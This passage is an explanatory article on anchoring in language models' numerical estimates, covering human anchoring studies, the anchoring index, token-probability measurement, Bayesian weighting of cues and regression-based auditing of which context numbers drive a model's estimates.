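# Identifying the reference points behind a language model's numerical judgments

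## How an earlier number can move a later estimate

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen, even when that number is irrelevant. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. Large language models show a similar effect, though its strength varies a lot between models. When a user asks a model for a price, a score or a forecast, the answer may shift with a figure the user mentioned, a score from earlier in the conversation, or the model's own previous answer. Most experiments on models copy their designs from the human studies.

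### The wheel experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate for African countries was 25% when the starting number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. The wheel's number had no bearing on UN membership, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

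An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for a few multiplications and seem to have anchored on the partial result, which is larger in the descending order. This matters for language models because a model's earlier answers and intermediate results usually stay in its context, the text on which it bases its next reply.

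### Asking for a comparison, or only showing a number

Many anchoring experiments use the same order as the wheel study, with a comparative question (is the answer above or below this number?) followed by an absolute one (what is the answer?). Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) adapted this into a two-turn conversation for language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In one item, they ask the model how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, and it may reply only "Higher" or "Lower". They then repeat the question without the 2,500, and the model has to give a figure.

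The alternative is to drop the comparison and just show an unrelated number. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) told students that they each needed an identification number, had them copy one between 1928 and 1935 onto a questionnaire, and later asked how many physicians the local phone book listed. The effect grew with how closely students had to attend to the number. It was small when they only had to check the colour of the ink, larger when they had to judge whether the number exceeded 1920 or 1940, and largest when they had to compare it with the number of physicians. Of the students who received a number, 79% said it had not influenced them, but their mean estimate was 322 physicians, compared with 221 among students who received no number. To test models, Huang and colleagues put a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question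 about a pelican's weight, and compared the answers with those to the question alone.

Merely showing people a number does not reliably shift their estimates. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, ran three studies with incidental numbers of the kind that might appear in a restaurant's name. They found no significant effect on price estimates, while the comparison design produced a robust effect. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* also lists a large multi-site replication attempt that found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original study. Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021), in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, showed Japanese adults only the number 150 or 25, then asked for the average weight of Czechs. The median estimates were 68 and 65 kilograms, a difference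 well within chance, and a second run found no anchoring either. It is unclear how far these results apply to models, because every number in a model's context is part of its input, while a person can overlook a number in a restaurant's name.

Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility, in which comparing the answer with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and those facts then influence the estimate. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard selective accessibility as already falsified. Time pressure did not strengthen anchoring in their four studies, so they would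 also discard the current version of insufficient adjustment.

### The anchoring index

Measuring the effect does not require settling that dispute. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. They then placed a low and a high anchor at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers and gave them to new participants. The measure that researchers take from this work is the anchoring index, the shift in the median estimate divided by the distance between the anchors:

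$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

For the wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the median was the same under both anchors, and an index of 1 means it moved as far as the anchors did. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* cites another of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, the length of the Mississippi, where anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles produced medians of 300 and 1,500. The index there is 1,200/1,930, or about 0.62. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

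They also take the absolute value of the ratio, so a model whose estimates move away from the anchor scores the same as one whose estimates move toward it. Keeping the sign is safer because it distinguishes these two effects. The index also compares the two anchors only with each other, so if both raise the estimate by the same amount, the result is zero. An auditor needs answers given without any anchor to detect that shift.

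### How a language model produces a number

A model writes a number in the same way as it writes anything else, one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, perhaps a common word, part of a rarer one, or a digit. From the text so far the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function known as softmax then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

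$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads the probability out. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. As Baptista, Stuart and Tran explain in *Large Language Models* (2026), the pick can be deterministic or random. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a valuation of 340 one time and 355 the next.

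Numbers often take several tokens. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) computes the probability of a fixed-length numeral by multiplying the probabilities of its digits, each conditional on the digits before it. If a model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.9, then 4 a probability of 0.5, then 2 a probability of 0.2, the numeral 342 has probability 0.09. When the length is not fixed, the model can also end the number after 34, which makes the answer about ten times smaller. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, point out that the order of magnitude may therefore not be settled until late in the generation. To estimate the distribution of a model's answers, they drew 100 samples for each prompt and took the mean and the median, as well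 as the greedy answer, all of which can differ.

If the token probabilities are available, an auditor can score a list of candidate answers instead of sampling. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) asked six fairly small open models the wheel question, with a roulette wheel landing on 10 or on 65. For each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, the procedure adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. It then rescales the results so that the 101 probabilities sum to one, and calculates the expected value, $\sum_i i\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the answer $i$%. The shift is the difference between the expected values under the two anchors, and it contains no sampling noise.

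The rescaling hides the probability the model gave to replies that are not on the list, which can be large. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) reports that smaller open models often failed to return a bare number as instructed, which made a weighted average over their most likely tokens meaningless.

Auditors have limited access to the probabilities that commercial models compute. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided any. Even a top-20 list can omit possible answers. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models give ratings from 0 to 5 and assigned any digit missing from the list the smallest log-probability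 on it. This slightly exaggerates the model's uncertainty. When no probabilities are available, the auditor has to run the same prompt many times and estimate the distribution from the replies.

### Why compare whole distributions

A single answer can hide an anchor's effect. Suppose a model gives 340 a probability of 0.90 and 350 a probability of 0.10, and a new number in the prompt changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The greedy answer is 340 both times, but the expected value rises from 341 to 344.5. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes the general problem in models that grade text, where taking only the most likely score discards the shape of the distribution and gives quite different assessments the same grade.

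*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an idea of how much information is lost by looking only at a model's most likely answer. Models scored pairs of responses from 1 to 9, and each pair already had a label for the better response. Going by the most likely score, the small model Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in 35% of pairs and the larger GPT-4o in 17%. On those tied pairs, the mean of the score distribution agreed with the label 69% and 72% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' outputs therefore contained a preference that the most likely score didn't show. The most likely answer can hide an anchor's small effect on an estimate in the same way.

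Testing for an anchor takes more care when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Wang and colleagues found that a brief explanation before the score narrowed the score distribution. For GPT-4o scoring single responses, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the narrowing to the model's commitment to one line of reasoning. Probabilities read off at the final number therefore describe the answer given that reasoning, and the anchor may already have affected the answer by changing the reasoning. To detect this, the auditor has to generate the reasoning afresh many times under each version of the prompt and compare the answers.

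The comparison tests only whether the distribution of answers changes when a number in the prompt changes, so it doesn't require treating the probabilities as beliefs. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against using token probabilities as a model's estimates of how likely things are in the world, and an auditor can accept that argument and still use the comparison.

### The auditor's question

Laboratory prompts usually contain one anchor, but a real conversation may hold a dozen numbers, several of them relevant. An auditor wants to know which of these numbers an estimate depends on, how strongly, and by what route. An estimate depends on a number if changing only that number would have changed the estimate. A reference point is any number the estimate actually depends on, and it is hidden if neither the answer nor the stated reasoning shows the dependence. An anchor, a number that may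 pull the estimate toward itself, is only a candidate reference point. The route is the path of the influence, which may go through the written reasoning or bypass it.

It isn't necessarily a mistake for an estimate to depend on an earlier number. Wilson and colleagues describe a study in which estate agents appraised a house higher when their information packet gave a higher listing price, and remark that this is hardly surprising because listing prices often do reflect appraised values.

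An invented example makes it possible to check methods against a known answer. A model values a flat, in thousands of euros, and its context contains three numbers: the listing price $L$, the user's guess $U$, and $P$, the model's own estimate for another flat in an earlier turn. By stipulation its estimate is

$$E = 120 + 0.10L + 0.40U + 0.10P$$

with one exception. If $U$ is more than 100 away from $L$, the rule uses $L$ in its place. The 120 stands for everything else about the flat, which stays fixed, and the rule has no randomness, whereas a real model's answers would scatter. With $L$ = 400, $U$ = 380 and $P$ = 300, the estimate is 120 + 40 + 152 + 30 = 342.

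The auditor sees the prompts and estimates but not the rule, and can easily misread the rule because of its exception. If the auditor tries 300 and 500 as the user's guess, the estimates are 310 and 390, so the anchoring index is 80/200 = 0.40, which equals the weight in the formula. If the auditor instead tries 200 and 600, which are both too far from the listing price to count, the estimate is 350 each time and the index is zero.

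## When relying on a number in the context is a mistake

Research on anchoring often conflates the claim that an estimate depends on a number with the claim that it should not. An experiment can establish the dependence, but calling it a mistake also requires a judgment about how informative the number is about the quantity being estimated. Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to choose the number, so they knew it was uninformative. In an ordinary conversation about a flat, no one has established how informative the listing price is.

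### From a shifted estimate to a bias

Written out in full, the usual argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The estimate was higher when the number in the context was higher.
2. Nothing else differed, so the number caused the shift.
3. The number carried no information about the quantity.
4. An estimate should move only as far as the available information warrants.
5. Therefore the estimate should not have moved, and the model made an error.

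Premise 2 depends on how carefully the experimenter swapped the numbers, and few people would dispute premise 4. Premise 3 is the main problem, and some papers build it into their definition of anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), for example, defines anchoring as a shift caused by an irrelevant number and calls it a robustness failure. The conclusion follows under that definition, but the experimenter still has to show that the particular number is irrelevant. If the number is a listing price, premise 3 is false, and the remaining premises show only that the estimate should have moved by some amount. To establish an error, the experimenter would have to show that the estimate moved further than the listing price warranted. Calling this a bias would also require errors in the same direction across many cases.

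Premise 3 also raises the question of whose information counts. An experimenter who picks a number at random knows that it is uninformative, but the model has only the information in the prompt. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords has presumably chosen 2,500 for some reason, so treating it as a hint is sensible, even if the inference turns out to be wrong. This defence doesn't apply to a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114, because the sentence shows where the number came from.

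This affects how to read the results of Huang and colleagues, who used both kinds of question. They found weaker effects with the unrelated numbers, and suggest that models connect such numbers less readily with the question. But the same pattern would appear if the models were treating the comparison figures as hints. It is therefore harder to prove that the larger effects are errors. They also report that most of the models they tested matched or exceeded the human index of 0.4 to 0.6. That range describes what people do, so a model could match it and still give a number far too much weight, or too little.

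### How far a number should move an estimate

Bayesian statistics gives a standard for premise 4. Suppose the model would estimate $\mu$ without the number (the prior), with an uncertainty given by the standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The number in the context is a signal $s$, which typically misses the true value by $\sigma_s$. If both errors follow a normal distribution, are independent of each other and have no systematic lean, the best estimate is an average in which each value counts in proportion to its precision, $1/\sigma^2$:

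$$\hat{E} = \frac{\mu/\sigma_0^2 + s/\sigma_s^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_s^2} = \mu + w\,(s-\mu), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

Take a prior of 300 with a standard deviation of 50 and a signal of 400. If the signal's standard deviation is also 50, then $w$ = 2,500/5,000 = 0.5 and the estimate should be 350. If the signal is less reliable, with a standard deviation of 100, then $w$ = 2,500/12,500 = 0.2 and the estimate should be 320.

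The weight $w$ is also this ideal estimator's anchoring index. With $w$ = 0.5, the estimate is 250 for a signal of 200 and 350 for a signal of 400, so the index is 100/200 = 0.5. That is in the middle of the human range, yet the estimator has made no error. Conversely, a low index can be a mistake. If the signal comes from a good survey with a standard deviation of 10, the weight should be 2,500/2,600, or about 0.96, so a model with an index of 0.1 ignores most of the survey's information. For a random number, the right weight is zero, so even an index of 0.1 is an error.

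In the flat example, the rule gives the user's guess a weight of 0.40 as long as it stays within 100 of the listing price. An auditor can't tell from the rule alone whether 0.40 is too much. Suppose records of earlier guesses and sale prices show that a weight of 0.20 would be right. With the listing price at 400, raising the guess from 380 to 480 adds 40 to the estimate. The evidence justifies only 20 of that increase, so the other 20 is an error.

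The assumption of independent errors can also fail. If the user read the listing and repeated its price with a small discount, the guess adds no information to the listing price, and the whole 0.40 counts the same evidence twice. The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. The model's earlier estimate for another flat has a weight of only 0.10, but even that is too much if the other flat is in a different city and has no bearing on this one.

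The formula also gives a signal the same weight no matter how far it is from the prior, which is too simple for real sources. A price of 4,000 where one expects about 400 is probably a typo, and a sensible estimator would largely ignore it. The flat rule's cut-off at 100 may be crude, but having a cut-off is reasonable.

### Known facts and invented quantities

Under the formula, a model that is certain of the answer should ignore the anchor, and a model that knows nothing should adopt any informative number it gets. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found almost exactly this pattern in one model. The paper introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that repeats classic psychology experiments on language models. Its anchoring test used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with one set of questions about general-knowledge quantities and another about invented commodities.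 Some prompts told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias, while others presented an ordinary estimation task. The prompts also gave the model an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none.

On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations of persona and wording, each with 150 to 160 items. On invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 when the prompt did not mention anchoring and from 0.98 to 1.01 when it did, so mentioning anchoring did not reduce the effect. None of these medians was close to 0.49, which Bose uses as the human benchmark.

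In an earlier draft, Bose called the pattern mechanical because the model returns the anchor whenever it has no stored answer, whatever the prompt says about the task. The published version gives equal weight to the view that it is rational for the model to use the only signal available. On that view, the model differs from people mainly in having no middle range, whereas people with partial knowledge rely partly on the anchor.

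The second reading works only if the model had some reason to treat the number as informative. A number openly drawn at random gives no information about the price of an invented commodity either. On 3 to 4% of the invented items, the model also rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. This suggests that the anchor was not always its only information and that it had some expectation about how large such a quantity could be.

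Bose proposes separating the readings with questions that vary in how much the model knows about the answer, but has not yet run them. If the index rose gradually as the model's knowledge became vaguer, that would look like weighing evidence. A jump from 0 to 1 would suggest that the model recalls an answer when it has one and otherwise repeats the anchor. A median of zero on known facts shows that the typical item did not move, but almost half of the items could have moved toward the anchor without changing the median.

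### Confidence without accuracy

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied the middle range that Bose's questions left out. They took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and put a sentence about a slot machine before each. In the one before the question about Gandhi's age at death, the machine stopped on 64 or 79. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, trained only to continue text, two had further training to follow instructions, and two were distilled, or trained on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

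For each question they computed the probabilities of nine candidate answers, first without an anchor and then with each one. Their measure of certainty is the highest probability that any candidate received without an anchor. Their measure of accuracy is the distance between the expected answer and the truth, again without an anchor. They then measured how much the anchor changed the distribution by the total variation distance:

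$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left|P(y_i \mid \text{no anchor}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor})\right|$$

The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Across the 600 comparisons, each standard deviation increase in certainty was associated with a 0.037 decrease in this distance. Accuracy did not significantly predict the distance once certainty was in the regression (p = 0.48), and the anchor shifted confident wrong answers no more than confident right ones. A repeat with 99 questions gave the same main results.

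The number came from a slot machine, so it was not evidence, and the right weight for it was zero at every level of confidence. The models' shifts still had the pattern one would expect from a rational response to evidence, because the Bayesian formula also uses the estimator's uncertainty rather than its accuracy, which nobody can know while estimating. Owusu and Feldman suggest a possible link with resource-rational theories of human anchoring, which treat anchoring as a reasonable compromise between the accuracy of an estimate and the effort of computing it.

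Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the anchor adds 0.5 to the logit of one of them. This would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.10 only to 0.15. The same change in logit moves the probability less when the model already strongly prefers the other answer, so confident models would look more resistant even if the anchor shifted the logit equally in all of them.

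The distance also counts shifts away from the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, the expected answer moved toward high anchors in 78 to 86% of cases but toward low anchors in only 50 to 64%, which is not much better than chance. For these models, some of what the regression treats as susceptibility to low anchors is probably just instability. In the base models, at least 92% of the shifts went toward the anchor.

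### The same number from two sources

A more direct test of premise 3 keeps the number the same and changes what the model is told about its origin. The auditor asks the same question twice, once describing the number as a random draw and once as a figure from a reliable source. Someone who weighs evidence should ignore the random number and use the reliable one, unless they already know the answer. If the model's answer moves equally far in both cases, the model is responding to the number without accounting for how reliable it is.

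In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran this test on six model configurations with 50 factual questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' collection. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the anchor either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". Jhang computed the anchoring index on logarithms so that equal ratios count as equal distances. If the true value is 200, the anchors are 300 and about 133, and estimates of 220 and 190 give an index of ln(220/190)/ln(300/133), or about 0.18.

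The table shows the mean index for the random number and how much the index rose when the same number came from the reliable source. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Index, random number | Added by the reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
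| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much as a careful estimator would. They ignored the random number but had anchoring indices of 0.43 and 0.49 when the number came from a reliable source. An auditor who ran only the reliable-source version would find a typically human degree of anchoring and might well report a bias. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to support a conclusion about either model.

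The source was wrong by a factor of 1.5 every time, so using it did not improve the answers. Jhang therefore treats the difference as a measure of sensitivity to the source, not accuracy, and notes that a model that can already answer correctly may reasonably ignore both versions. This may be why Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers hardly changed at high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol, however, could already answer correctly 80% of the time in a trial round with ten other questions. If the same held for the 50 main questions, following the source completely on only the remaining fifth would produce an index of 0.20. An index of 0.43 would mean that the model also followed the source on questions it could have answered correctly.

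Jhang registered the hypotheses in advance, but the comparison between sources did not qualify as a confirmatory test for any of the six configurations, so those figures are descriptive. The confirmatory test for anchoring on random numbers went ahead only for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and found no significant effect in either. In the random version, Jhang also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number. Jhang mentions no such question for the reliable-source version, so the two versions may have differed in more than the description of the source.

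The paper's main purpose was to test whether a model gives better judgments when it has to produce five weighted estimates instead of one. Doing so did not consistently reduce anchoring on random numbers. The index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, both with very wide intervals, and it changed by less than 0.06 for the other four models.

Another experiment in the same paper applied the idea to everyday decisions by asking the model for the probability that one of two options was better for someone. Labeling an option as the status quo, while saying that the label was random, moved the average answer by less than two percentage points in every configuration. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had studied the person's situation moved it by more than five points. Jhang identifies AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues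 presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, as the most similar work to the anchoring test. It separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways a prompt can introduce them.

### Deference, contrast and copying

Anchoring is one reason a model can give a number the wrong weight. Another is deference, where the model adopts a figure because of who proposed it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) looks at requests for a price and separates the suggested price, which supplies a value, from the authority of the person suggesting it, which supplies credibility. The paper uses "confirmation bias" to mean a model's tendency to reinforce what the prompt presupposes, even when the information available to the model does not support it.

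The source-label test can't by itself distinguish deference from good use of evidence, because both make an estimate follow a credible source more closely than a random one. Varying how much the speaker knows while keeping the speaker's wishes fixed helps separate them. If a user says "I know nothing about property, but I'd like it to be 380" and the estimate moves as far as it would for a surveyor's 380, the model is deferring to the user. If the estimate moves just as far when a slot machine produces the 380, the speaker is irrelevant and anchoring is the better description.

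In a contrast effect, the estimate moves away from the number, so the signed anchoring index is negative. After valuing a villa at 2,000, a model might value an ordinary flat lower than it otherwise would, because the flat looks modest by comparison. If some questions in a test produce contrast and others anchoring, the average index may be close to zero even though most of the estimates depend on the number. Negative dependence can also be correct, and not a contrast effect, as when two heirs split a fixed sum and a larger share for one leaves a smaller share for the other.

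A model that copies the number in the context will have an index close to 1, as in Bose's invented quantities, but so will a rational estimator with no prior knowledge. One way to tell them apart is to ask for a quantity that the model has to derive. If the context gives a price of 5 thousand euros per square metre and the question is about the price of a 70-square-metre flat, a model that uses the information will answer 350 thousand, while one that copies will answer 5 thousand. Another way is to supply two equally credible figures. A model that weighs them should give an answer between them, and one that copies will repeat one of them.

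Copying can also spoil the measurement when the number in the prompt is the quantity that the evaluator scores. This happens in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), which uses short passages of student writing and a metric based on the number of errors a model reports. If the prompt mentions five errors and the passage contains five, a model can get a perfect count by listing any five things. The paper therefore examines only how far the prompt moves the count and distorts the score, not the internal mechanism.

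A match between an answer and a figure in the prompt is weak evidence of copying. In another of Jhang's experiments, four models solved probability problems that contained several percentages. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, a figure from the problem appeared in 40 of 128 responses. On a scale from 0 to 13, only one response repeated a figure, yet the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points. Changing the scale made literal repetition difficult but did not improve the reasoning.

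### An asking price, a market forecast and a rounded guess

An asking price is informative because sellers usually know something about their property and recent sales nearby, but sellers also want a high price. A model should therefore correct for the expected markup before weighting the asking price. If asking prices in the area run 5% above sale prices, an asking price of 400 suggests a value of about 381. With the earlier prior of 300 and equal reliability, the estimate should be about 340. A model that answers 350 has given the asking price a reasonable weight but has not corrected for the markup.

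In a negotiation, it is harder to tell when relying on a number is a mistake. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, instructed language models playing sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and found that models are susceptible to anchoring much as people are. According to Jhang's summary of their results, reasoning models were less susceptible. But a buyer who raises an offer after a high opening price is not necessarily making a mistake, since that price may reveal something about the least the seller would accept. The buyer's mistake is to respond as though the seller had chosen the price without trying to influence the offer. Measuring this error would require knowing how strongly opening prices predict sellers' limits in that setting.

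With a market forecast, the danger is often that a model relies on it too little. Suppose a model would put an event at 50%, and an active prediction market has it at 70%. The market price pools the information of many traders, so moving to 68%, which gives the price a weight of 0.9, may be sensible. Whether that answer is useful depends on what the user plans to do with it. A user who wants an independent opinion to average equally with the market will end up giving the market a weight of 0.95 (half directly, plus 0.9 of the other half) while believing it to be 0.5. The model's reliance on the price is a mistake only if the user wanted an independent opinion and the model knew that.

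Forecasting questions may also contain a threshold that nobody offered as a forecast. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies whether models' values influence their factual answers. Some of its questions describe a bet about a donation, with a good outcome if the answer falls on one side of a threshold. The researchers set thresholds at the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates with the higher threshold, even when the good outcome lay below the threshold in both cases. People tend to set thresholds near plausible values, so a small shift would be defensible, though how small depends on what the model could infer about how the threshold was chosen.

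When an expert says "about 400", the figure should get less weight than an exact one from the same expert. Suppose the expert's own error has a standard deviation of 40. With an exact figure of 400 and the same prior as before, the weight should be 2,500/(2,500 + 1,600), or 0.61, and the estimate 361. If the expert rounds to the nearest hundred, the unrounded figure could be anywhere between 350 and 450. Rounding therefore adds an error with a standard deviation of $100/\sqrt{12}$, or about 29, which raises the total standard deviation to about 49 and lowers the weight to 0.51 and the estimate to 351. A model that answers 361 in both cases has ignored the rounding. A model that gives more weight to "403" than to "about 400" regardless of the source makes a different mistake, because a user who knows nothing about the market can also name a precise figure.

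## Inferring the weights from many past judgments

An auditor has to estimate how much weight a model gives a number before judging whether that weight is too much. If the model has already made a few hundred estimates, regression is an easy way to start, because it needs neither new prompts nor access to the model's internals. It finds the weights that best reproduce those estimates from the numbers in the context. But it is limited to whatever variation the past conversations contain.

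### From conversations to weights

Suppose an auditor has a log of 200 conversations in which a model valued a flat. The auditor makes a table with one row per conversation, putting the model's estimate in one column and the features of the context, or cues, in the others. For each number in the context, the auditor records its value, what it measures, who supplied it (the user, a document or the model itself) and how far into the conversation it appeared. The auditor also records the distances between numbers, because a model may disregard a guess that is far from the listing price. If a number is missing, the auditor uses a separate marker instead of zero, because a zero would be analysed as a real price.

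The auditor then fits an equation to the rows:

$$E_i = b_0 + b_1X_{i1} + b_2X_{i2} + \dots + b_kX_{ik} + e_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the estimate in conversation $i$, $X_{ij}$ is the value of cue $j$ in that conversation, and $e_i$ is the error, the estimate minus the equation's prediction. Least squares chooses the values of $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each $b_j$ is a cue weight, the difference in the estimate associated with a one-unit difference in cue $j$ when the other coded cues are equal.

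Position and source are easy to code wrongly. The auditor usually wants to know whether late guesses have more weight, which requires a column for position multiplied by the value of the guess. A column for position alone tests whether estimates are higher when the guess comes late. For example, if $t$ is the turn in which the user gave the guess $U$, and the fitted equation contains $0.20U + 0.05tU$, a guess from turn 1 has a weight of 0.25 and a guess from turn 4 has a weight of 0.40.

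The last step is to test the equation on conversations that played no part in the fitting, say 50 of the 200. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (E_i-\hat{E}_i)^2}{\sum_i (E_i-\bar{E})^2}$$

where $\hat{E}_i$ is the predicted estimate and $\bar{E}$ the average estimate. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the equation does no better than predicting the average every time. An equation with many cues and few rows often does well on the rows it was fitted to and badly on new ones.

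Short histories limit this method. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to estimate how much weight individual people put on features such as length when they rated chatbot answers. The 1,396 participants differed in stable ways, but they had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate individual weights well. Using a person's own history or stated priorities improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together improved them by 1.11.

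### Policy capturing and the lens model

Psychologists have used this kind of regression on human judges since the 1950s. They call it policy capturing or judgment analysis, which Stewart (2022) treats as two names for the same procedure. The method grew out of the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. In this model, people cannot observe the quantity they are judging, so they infer it from cues that are imperfectly related to it.

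*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application by Kenneth Hammond. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond used correlations and regression to describe how each clinician used the factors and how the factors related to the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the test scores was 0.47.

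Running one regression on the judgments and another on the true values makes it possible to break accuracy into parts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the lens model equation as

$$r_a = R_e\,R_s\,G + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

For a model that values flats, the terms mean the following:

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the model's estimates and the actual sale prices.
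- $R_e$ is the correlation between the sale prices and the predictions of the regression fitted to them. It measures how predictable sale prices are from the coded cues.
- $R_s$ is the corresponding correlation for the model's estimates, and measures how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces them.
- $G$, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the model's weights lead to much the same ranking of flats as the best weights would.
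- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions miss. It can be above zero if the model makes good use of a cue that nobody coded, or uses a coded cue in a nonlinear way.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers on human judgment. On average, achievement was 0.55, with $G$ at 0.81, $R_e$ at 0.79, $R_s$ at 0.80 and $C$ at 0.05. Putting the averages into the equation gives 0.53 rather than 0.55 because an average of products differs from a product of averages. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88).

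An auditor can infer the model's weights without the sale prices, but needs the prices to check whether the weights are right. Even then, a high $G$ doesn't prove that they are. If two cues always rise and fall together, a model that uses the wrong one will still match the best equation perfectly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses an organisation as the benchmark instead of the true values, and tests whether language models weight the same cues as the organisation does, in the same direction and to the same degree.

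### Letting candidate reference points compete

Sometimes the number that matters appears nowhere in the context, and the auditor can only guess what it is. Economists have this problem with prospect theory, which assumes that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. There, the term has a narrower meaning: the value that separates gains from losses. Nobody can observe that value directly, so Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, inferred it from choices. They asked 139 students and employees at a Moldovan university to make 70 choices, each between two gambles, with payoffs of up to a week's salary.

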